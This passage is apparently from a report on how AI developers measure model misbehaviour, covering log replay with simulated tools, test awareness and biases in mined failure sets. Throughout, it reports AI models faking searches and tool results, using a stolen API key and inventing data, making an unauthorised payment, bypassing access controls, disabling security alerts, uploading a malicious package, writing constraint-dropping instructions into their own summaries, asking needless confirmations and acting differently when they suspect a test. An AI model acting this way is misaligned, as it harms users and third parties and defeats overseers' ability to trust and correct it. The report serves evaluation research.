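- **The original run.** If the new model repeats a call, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can also reproduce faults such as a service that was briefly unavailable, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
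- **A copy of the code from that moment.** The simulator can run commands on it in an isolated container, as long as they don't need a network.
- **A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other runs.** This shows the simulator what real output from a given tool looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

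The researchers tried this on the roughly 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's staff, sampled uniformly from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 continued runs that GPT-5.4 had begun, while a second copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the shared prefix with two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and combining them helped more.

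The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the simulator's success was not just due to a weak judge, but the result applies to only one judge. In December 2026, OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a replay is artificial, and that models are getting better at spotting them. A better check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in replays and real runs. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding runs with simulated tools, the rates of different kinds of misalignment were similar to those in the real runs.

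This method could work less well for dangerous episodes. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different path. In the invented episode, a well-behaved model might message the security team and ask for approval. The older model never did that, so the record contains no reply for the simulator to copy. A quick, made-up approval would make the test easy, while silence would put the new model under at least as much time pressure as the old one. The safer the new model is, the more often the simulator will have to make up the replies that determine how hard the test is.

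The aids also depend on access to the files involved. OpenAI has snapshots of its own staff's code, but a developer may not have snapshots of a customer's files. A filter could therefore find a dangerous run that the developer cannot realistically replay.

### Replay from public conversations

Researchers outside the companies can't use private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried replay on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour differed from the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private data. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a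 given measure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the replays predict 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the real number could therefore be from about 1 to 110. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a particular failure is twice as common as a developer would accept.

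The predictions were worse for six categories that the researchers associate with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, because about 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Conversations this short are unlikely to contain anything like the six-step episode above.

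Ordinary conversations may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, but the evidence is ambiguous. Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned behaviour of any kind in the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating scenarios that provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. The replays may detect a general tendency towards safety that also holds in dangerous situations. But Petri's overall scores may instead reflect everyday failures, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance, in which case the agreement would reveal little about rare, serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

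### Whether the model recognises a replay

Replay has a clear advantage over most written tests because models are much less likely to recognise it as a test. GPT-5.2, serving as the detector, classed nearly every traditional evaluation as a test, but only 5.38% of production conversations. In many of those conversations, users seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Williams and colleagues also measured metagaming, in which the model reasons about how others oversee or score it. They found it in 0.12% of production conversations and in 62% to 76% of records from alignment evaluations. In replays, the rates of test classification, metagaming and unprompted remarks about alignment tests were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

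These figures come from a uniform sample and from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. They provide almost no information about dangerous episodes. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the detector classified every dangerous one as a test, those conversations would account for only 0.01 percentage points of the 5.38%.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked more directly at whether the task itself can reveal to a model that it is being tested. They distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, for example by implausible tool output. They collected records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a language model summarise the task in each. They then ran these ordinary tasks through a simulated version of Claude Code built on Petri.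 They also used the simulator for invented scenarios in which a model helping with AI research could sabotage safety work.

The researchers showed models pairs of records and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. On the ordinary tasks, the best model picked the simulated record 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. But all the models tested this way judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real records. Both sets of simulated records came from the same simulator, so the tasks probably account for much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of the research scenarios when it could reason first, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

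Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model with this information could reasonably infer that it is being tested. But they add that if the same tasks also occur in deployment, the tasks will raise the same suspicion there, and the test will still be a reasonable guide to real behaviour.

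This qualification is a reason to prefer episodes from a log. The task in a replayed episode really occurred, so if it arouses suspicion, it probably did in the original situation too. The sabotage scenarios were invented, and a real dangerous episode may look less contrived. The advantage holds only if the rest of the replay is convincing. To check this, one could run the detector on the real dangerous episodes and on their replays, and compare the two rates with each other rather than with the 5.38% for all traffic.

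Newer models also recognise tests more easily. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to separate evaluation records from real ones. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three families of proprietary models the newest scored highest. Models don't always write that they have recognised a test, so Anthropic has also looked for signs of recognition in its models' internal activity. In 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, this evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum writer cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

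### The same decision in a test and in real work

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured that effect for one kind of decision, how an agent responds to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. They compared six models' behaviour in a safety test about respecting warnings with the same models' behaviour at comparable points in anonymised Codex logs. They counted the safe choice as a success and defined the gap as the difference in success rates between the two settings.

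All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). If a model ignored warnings in half of its test cases, a gap of that size would put the real rate between about 13% and 40%.

The researchers' explanation is that the models misidentified the purpose of the test. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were in an evaluation. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they identified it as a test of resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will treat ignoring the warning as the correct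 response.

Those figures show only a correlation, since harder cases might have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment to see whether the agent's beliefs about the test affected its results. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it.

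The study's test cases match the real cases only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. It also covered only six models, which is a small sample. The test was still useful for ranking models, since those that scored better on it tended to do better in production.

Even in real production work, the models said they were being evaluated in 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases with warnings. Such remarks were far rarer in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The size of the gap means little because the models, products and measures differ, but its direction fits the British researchers' argument that some tasks look like tests wherever they occur.

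The comment in the settings file is the part of the invented episode most likely to cause trouble when a developer replays it. A new model may wait for approval if it takes the comment as a genuine rule, but it may turn off the check and appear reckless if it takes the comment as a planted instruction. Recording how the model interpreted the comment, as well as what it did, would help the developer tell a dangerous model from a confused one.

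## What a test set of flagged failures measures

Suppose the developer of the invented log turns all 610 flagged and confirmed failures into test cases, and a new model fails on 11% of them. The developer wants to know how often the new model will fail in use:

P(new model fails in deployment)

The test measures a different probability, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(new model fails | old model failed and the filter flagged it)

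The 11% describes the new model only in situations where an older model went wrong and the filter scored the result above its threshold.

### Two different averages

Let c stand for a context, meaning everything a model has in front of it when it responds. Let d(c) be that context's share of the traffic, old(c) and new(c) the chances that the two models fail in it, and s(c) the chance that the filter flags the old model's failure and reviewers confirm it. If the developer cuts the episode before the old model's failure, that failure has no effect on what the new model does next. Adding up over all contexts then gives

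wanted = Σ d(c) × new(c)

measured = Σ [d(c) × old(c) × s(c) × new(c)] / Σ [d(c) × old(c) × s(c)]

Both lines are weighted averages of the new model's failure rates. The weights in the upper line depend only on how common each context is, while those in the lower line also depend on how often the old model failed there and how likely the filter was to flag those failures. A context where the old model never failed, or where the filter never flags failures, has zero weight in the lower line, so the new model could fail there every time without changing its score.

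OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives two failure rates for harassment. The rate was 21% on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of production prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The rate estimated from replays of ordinary conversations was 0.0466%.

No single factor converts a failure rate on Challenging Prompts into a production rate. Williams and colleagues later measured GPT-5.4's production rates. Its failure rate on Challenging Prompts was 61 times its production rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times its production rate for graphic violence. GPT-5.4 failed more often on the violence prompts (16.9%) than on the sexual-content prompts (6.7%), but in production its sexual-content failures were eight times as common as its violence failures.

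### An unchanged model that seems to improve

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same context, so a recorded failure may come from a context where the model usually fails or from one where it usually does well. Most failures from contexts where the model usually does well won't recur in a replay. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

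In this invented example, each context occurs once in the log and the filter flags every failure. The last column shows what happens when the developer replays the recorded failures with the model that produced them.

| Contexts | Number | Chance of failure | Recorded failures | Failures on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| Low-risk | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
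| All | 101,000 | 1.5% | 1,500 | 260 |

The unchanged model fails again in 260 of the 1,500 cases, or 17%. Because the developer collected only cases in which the model had failed, comparing the two results would wrongly suggest that 83% of the failures have gone away. The 17% is also a poor estimate of how often the model fails in deployment, because it is nearly 12 times the deployment rate.

More generally, if μ is the average failure rate across contexts and σ² is the variance of that rate, an unchanged model's expected failure rate on its own recorded failures is

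μ + σ² / μ

In the example, μ is 0.0149 and σ² is 0.00235, which gives a replay failure rate of 0.173. If every context had the same risk of failure, the variance would be zero and the replays would fail at the deployment rate. If every context either always or never led to a failure, every replay would fail. Real traffic lies between these extremes, and a developer can't tell where from a single record of each episode.

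Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, the model continued the attack in most of the runs. The original outcome was therefore lucky, and anyone who judged the model by that record alone would have thought it safer than it was.

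The obvious remedy is to run the old model on the test set again and compare the new model with that result. In the example, the old model's score becomes 17% instead of 100%, and an unchanged model no longer seems to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for factual errors. It compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users reported an error by an earlier model. It measures how often each model repeats the reported error and how often it makes any error at all. The second measure matters because a model can avoid the reported error and make a new one.

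Rerunning the old model doesn't make the comparison fair, however. Suppose a new model also produces 1,500 failures in deployment but has different weak points. It fails half the time in a different 1,000 contexts and 1% of the time everywhere else, including the old model's 1,000 high-risk contexts. Only about 10 of the old model's 1,500 recorded failures come from the new model's weak points, so the new model fails on about 20 of the 1,500 test cases, or 1.3%. It therefore looks 13 times safer than the old model, even though the two fail equally often in deployment.

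If the developer had collected failures from the new model's log instead, the old model would have appeared 13 times safer. A test set with equal numbers of failures from each model's log would be fair to both, but the developer can't build one until the new model has been in use.

Jailbreak tests have the same problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says is to be expected given how the prompts were made. The improvement may well be real, but this test would tend to favour any model that wasn't among the original targets.

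A developer might also try to filter out chance failures by replaying each failure ten times with the old model and keeping only those that recur at least once. In the example, that would keep nearly all of the 500 failures from high-risk contexts and about 96 of the 1,000 from low-risk contexts. The resulting test set would be more consistent, but it would omit about 900 failures from the low-risk contexts, which produced two-thirds of the real failures. Many low-risk contexts can together cause more harm than a few high-risk ones, yet the test set would consist mostly of failures from high-risk contexts.

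### A changed mix of failures

A new model can also change which kinds of failure are common. In the invented log, the filter flagged 600 of the 800 overt failures and 10 of the 200 inconspicuous ones. Suppose a new model halves the number of overt failures and triples the number of inconspicuous ones. Suppose too that the old model fails again on 20% of the test cases of each kind when rerun, and that the new model's failure rates on the test cases change in the same proportions as in deployment, to 10% for overt cases and 60% for inconspicuous ones.

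| | Overt | Inconspicuous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's failures in deployment | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New model's failures in deployment | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Cases in the mined test set | 600 | 10 | 610 |
| Old model's failures on the test set | 120 | 2 | 122 |
| New model's failures on the test set | 60 | 6 | 66 |

The number of failures on the test falls by 46%, from 122 to 66, while the true total stays at 1,000. The new model's failure rate on the test is 11%, the figure given at the start of this section. Rerunning the old model doesn't help, because the developer has already done that.

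The error arises because the test set underweights inconspicuous failures, which make up 20% of all dangerous episodes but only 1.6% of the test set. Even if the new model failed on all 10 inconspicuous test cases, its total failures would be 70, still well below the old model's 122. With overt failures halved, the test would therefore show an improvement no matter how common inconspicuous failures became in deployment.

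The 46% figure also assumes that the new model's extra inconspicuous failures happen in the same kinds of context as the old model's. If they happened elsewhere, the new model would fail on only 2 of the 10 inconspicuous test cases, as the old one did, and the apparent improvement would be 49%.

Changes this large happen between real models. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task in 45.0 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 17.6. Over the same upgrade, lying about tools, which includes inventing results that a tool never returned, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000. A test set made mostly of needless confirmations would have shown a large improvement, even though lying about tools more than tripled.

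The developer can see part of this problem by reporting each kind of failure separately. In the example, failures on the 10 inconspicuous cases rise from 2 to 6, which is a warning sign but could easily be chance with so few cases. To give those cases more weight in the total, the developer would have to estimate how many similar failures the filter missed.

### Challenging Prompts against a uniform sample

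OpenAI has compared how well a mined test set and replays of a uniform sample predicted the rates it later measured in production. The mined set was Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI uses in its system cards and to help decide whether to release a model.

Williams and colleagues looked at three upgrades: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. For each upgrade and each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they checked whether each method had correctly predicted if the rate would rise or fall, which gave 27 cases. A tie, in which a model scored the same as its predecessor, counted as a wrong answer.

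| Cases | Number | Uniform replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

For larger changes, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%, barely better than chance. Neither method was much use for smaller changes. But the direction of a small change may mean little, because misbehaviour rates drift while a single model is in use. For the typical category, this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next.

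Extremism and violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime or similar harm) account for five of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong. This table gives real and replay rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Upgrade | Real rate | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Rate in uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.7 → 1.3 |
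| Extremism | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 19.7 → 24.9 | 4.1% → 2.1% | 14.8 → 6.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 |

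All four models had perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so the test could not distinguish between them, although real extremism rates rose, fell and rose again. The prompts had become too easy for these models, but GPT-5.5 later failed on 7.5% of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

Replay got all three directions right, but this is less impressive than it sounds because its forecast for the new model was 1.3 every time, and only the figure for the older model varied. The real rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6. These rates also represent very few cases and are close to the method's limit, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about one in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000.

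On violent wrongdoing, Challenging Prompts gave the wrong direction for all three upgrades, with scores improving when production got worse and vice versa. This could happen if a new model did worse on the old hard cases but better on the requests that most users send. It could also be chance, since OpenAI reported significant improvements for GPT-5.4 in only two categories, neither of them violent wrongdoing, and otherwise described the model as about level with GPT-5.2. The published results don't settle which explanation is right.

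### Weak points of the comparison

Nine categories and three upgrades provide little evidence. The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 large changes, and replay was right in all five. If each disagreement were a coin toss, one method or the other would be right in all five about one time in 16. Three of the five were ties in the extremism category. Without extremism, replay was right in 17 of the 24 remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. For large changes, the counts were nine and seven out of ten. Much of replay's advantage therefore comes from extremism, where the mined set no longer distinguished between models.

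The comparison between the two methods also wasn't quite fair. The researchers applied the same graders to the replays and to production traffic, while the Challenging Prompts scores came from OpenAI's system cards. If a grader is too strict about some harmless type of reply, the error raises both the replay forecast and the production rate, so the forecast still looks accurate.

Williams and colleagues then tested whether either method could predict GPT-5.4's actual rates. A mined set doesn't produce such a rate directly, so they fitted a line for each category:

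log(production rate) = α × log(Challenging Prompts failure rate) + β

The values of α and β come from fitting a line to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and this line was used to predict GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for estimating two parameters, so some of the errors may come from the line used for the conversion rather than from the prompts.

Replay's forecasts were more accurate in six of the nine categories. For non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with other crimes, GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts. Applying the line to that score gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while replay's forecast was 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4. For harassment, the mined set's forecast of 47.6 was closer to the real rate of 63.4 than replay's 36.5.

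The researchers' main test scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the actual number of failures, then averaged the difference in score between the methods across the nine categories. Flipping the signs of the nine differences in every possible combination gives 2⁹ = 512 averages. Of these, 24 favoured replay at least as much as the real one, so p = 24/512, or 0.047.

That figure is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the paper states that the result should not be called confirmatory. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and those forecasts gave a p-value of 0.13. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts before looking at the production results. The new forecasts gave a p-value of 0.006. After looking, the researchers found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, which raised the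 p-value to 0.047. The correction made replay look worse, which counts against any suspicion that they adjusted the analysis to favor their method.

The researchers also compared replay with a baseline that was harder to beat, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour that they tracked, including deception, replay was better in 11 but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). They had also copied one of GPT-5.2's rates incorrectly, and correcting it made replay's result even worse.

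Replay predicted the real rate more accurately than last period's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the researchers selected those categories by the outcome, so any forecast of no change must be wrong in them by at least that factor. A developer can't know before a release which categories will change that much.

The mined set did no better against this simple assumption. In five of its nine categories, GPT-5.2's rate was closer to the outcome than the forecast from Challenging Prompts. Assuming no change also gave smaller errors where they mattered most. For non-violent wrongdoing, it gave 13.3, close to the actual 11.4, while the mined set's forecast was about 16 times too low.

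### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, the faked web search described earlier, shows both the main advantage of replay and its largest error. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no test set mined from the logs of earlier models could have contained it. In the notation above, old(c) was zero everywhere, so the behaviour had no weight.

An audit of a uniform replay would have found this failure before GPT-5.1's release. Replaying ordinary traffic can therefore reveal failures that nobody has written a test for, at least when they are fairly common.

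By the time GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had measured calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. Using that rate as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of three, whereas the replay forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Flaws in the replay software probably caused that error, and a uniform sample doesn't protect against them. Most errors were much smaller, with a median factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts that OpenAI reports. But a developer who sees an unusual forecast can't easily tell whether the model has changed or the simulation has failed.

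### What mined sets are good for

For some questions, the developer wants the conditional probability. If a particular jailbreak worked on the last model, the developer needs to know whether it works on the next one, however rarely users try it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checking the model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods.

Mined sets also let developers compare models on hard cases using far fewer tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI reports 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, or 0.135% and 0.063% of tasks. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of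 that size at the 5% significance level. If the old model failed half the time on a mined set and the new one failed a quarter of the time, about 55 cases per model would be enough.

Fifty-five cases are also few enough for people to read in full and work out why the model failed, which they can't learn from a failure rate. But the result applies only to situations like those 55.

Hard cases are useful partly because models do so well on easy ones. OpenAI introduced its production benchmarks because scores on its earlier tests were close to perfect, and it deliberately made the new benchmarks harder so that they would provide a useful signal. A mined set can lose that signal too, as the extremism scores show. Adding newer failures restores it but makes scores harder to compare over time.

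A model's score can change even between reports published weeks apart. OpenAI reported a failure rate of 16.3% for GPT-5.1 on non-violent wrongdoing in March 2026, and 1.0% in April. The company says that it scores the latest versions of older models and that the evaluations vary somewhat. Whatever the reason, a developer should compare a new model only with older models tested at the same time and in the same way.

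Grader mistakes can also have a large effect when many test cases resemble each other. GPT-5.5's failure rate on the hate prompts was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A few such prompts can dominate a category in a mined set, while in ordinary traffic they would affect the failure rate only in proportion to how often they occur.

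A developer also needs to keep the test cases out of training. Flagged failures are valuable training examples, but a model trained on them may do well on the test without being safer elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.4's prompt injection tests came from the same data as its training, so they didn't measure resistance to new attacks. Half the prompts in GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak test came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

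The case for mined sets is strongest for events that a uniform sample would almost certainly miss. After four incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million internal records, mostly from testing and training. It found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. A uniform sample of a million records would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven runs.

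In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, where people rarely ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but they show that the newer models are still dangerous in a situation that has already occurred once. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Anthropic had not anticipated anything like these incidents in its earlier tests, so it could build this test only after the harm had occurred.

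## Which episodes filters miss

The filter in the invented log missed 390 of the 1,000 dangerous episodes because it scored them too low. Real episodes can drop out for other reasons, some of them before any classifier runs. An episode can reach a mined test set only if the developer stores the traffic and can search it, and if the episode runs long enough for the model to do something. Someone must also be looking for that kind of failure, and the filter must be able to detect its signs.

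### Traffic outside the search

The ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues left out a lot of traffic, including Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attachments and the API (the interface through which outside software calls a model). Excluding traffic lowers recall just as adding a stage to the chain would. If a third of dangerous episodes were in excluded channels, the hypothetical filter's recall would fall from 61% to 41%.

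The excluded episodes probably differ in kind as well as number from those in eligible conversations. Businesses use the API to connect models to their own databases and customers, so a mistake there can do more damage than one in a chat window. People may also choose Temporary Chats for the subjects they most want to keep private. Researchers can't measure these differences from the eligible conversations alone.

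OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under Zero Data Retention, an option for eligible API customers, the company does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps because the law requires it to report them. Automated checks still run on each exchange as it happens, but if OpenAI later discovers a new kind of failure, it can't search this traffic for earlier examples.

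Anthropic requires business customers who use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expects the rule to be unpopular but considers it essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

Some failures take longer than 30 days to discover. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of three June incidents until August or September. Those incidents involved OpenAI's own models under development or testing. If they had happened in customer traffic with a 30-day retention limit, the records would have been deleted before anyone knew to look for them.

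### Episodes stopped before the model acts

Many AI products have a classifier that blocks dangerous requests before the model answers. When it blocks a request, the log contains the request and a standard refusal, so a search for bad conduct by the model finds nothing. OpenAI acknowledges that such safeguards limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them.

Blocking requests before the model answers them can leave its failure rate without the classifier very uncertain. Suppose users send 1,000 requests for help with malware and a classifier blocks the 900 most explicit ones. The model complies with 5 of the other 100. Without the classifier, its failure rate would be 0.5% if it refused all 900 blocked requests and 90.5% if it complied with all of them. The log is consistent with either figure, and the difference matters once an attacker gets around the classifier.

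A monitor can also cut an episode short. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if it detects a potential problem. The documentation warns that a flag doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed its instructions. If the monitor stops an agent while the agent is listing the files in a backup folder, the record may not show whether the agent was about to delete the files or only count them.

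Containment can also make episodes harder for filters to detect. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If an agent tries to upload a private file to a public website, the connection now fails, which looks much like an ordinary technical fault.

Blocked requests are easy to recover if the developer stores them. Each one is a complete prefix, so the developer can replay it with the classifier switched off and see what the model does. OpenAI similarly disables certain safeguards in its cybersecurity evaluations so that the results reflect what a model can do. The Hugging Face breach began in one of those evaluations, which shows why such replays need strong isolation. An agent stopped halfway through a task is harder to replay because the replay also needs simulated tools.

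### Failures that belong to no category

Most filters look for known problems from a list, as the graders in the study by Williams and colleagues did. A hate speech grader will miss a made-up web search, however well it detects hate speech. A search limited to established categories would have had no grader for calculator hacking when it first appeared.

A failure can also appear in a part of the record that a filter doesn't check. When an agent on a long task fills its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased model that added unrelated instructions to these summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue'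 behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that in one passage the model wrote that it did not answer to corporations or governments. The instructions resemble a jailbreak, but the model wrote them itself, so a jailbreak filter that scored only users' messages would have missed them.

Human reviewers also rely on categories, and they can leave an episode unreported if it fits none of them. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. Outside researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and decided not to disclose it. The company said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according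 to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had no category that required it to report the episode, and it then said it would develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

### Failures that leave no signal

A search based on users' reactions finds a failure only if the user notices it, mentions it, and uses wording that the filter recognises. If those steps have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 80%, the search finds 12% of failures.

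Two of the cases OpenAI published in September 2026 would probably have passed unnoticed. In one, a model got a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found someone else's API key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source named in the question. In the other, a model had to list large lakes and cite a web page. It worked out the answer with code, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. A reader would have no obvious reason to doubt the false earnings figures, and the list of lakes was correct.

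Users who know the subject are more likely to object to a wrong answer. Sheahan describes a user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its centre was. ChatGPT gave the details of a different, much weaker earthquake, and the user challenged it several times. Someone asking out of curiosity might have accepted the answer. Harm to third parties is even harder to detect. ChatGPT repeatedly advised another user on how to make a girl cry, and the search found the conversation because the user became anxious. The girl wasn't part of the conversation, so her reaction couldn't appear in the log.

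A grader that reads the whole record can find episodes that nobody complained about, but only if the record includes the evidence. In June 2026, a model related to GPT-5.6 Sol found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made an unauthorised payment to complete its task. The result alone would have looked like success, but the model's written reasoning showed that it had questioned whether it had permission and then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned", Forlini reports.

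Outside researchers usually can't see this reasoning. Williams and colleagues measured how much it matters by replaying public WildChat conversations and hiding the reasoning from the grader. For categories of misaligned behaviour, the average error in the forecasts rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). These were single replies in ordinary chats, so the result is weak evidence about agents, whose reasoning may be the only place where an unauthorised payment looks suspicious.

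A grader can miss a failure even when it has the evidence, if it was set up to assess something else. Another OpenAI model bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data. Its reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The automated grader, which was scoring the research task, did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct.

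Recognizing an episode can also require context from outside the record. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts and disabled them. A reviewer who didn't know what the alerts were for might have seen only an agent following instructions.

### Episodes unlike the training data

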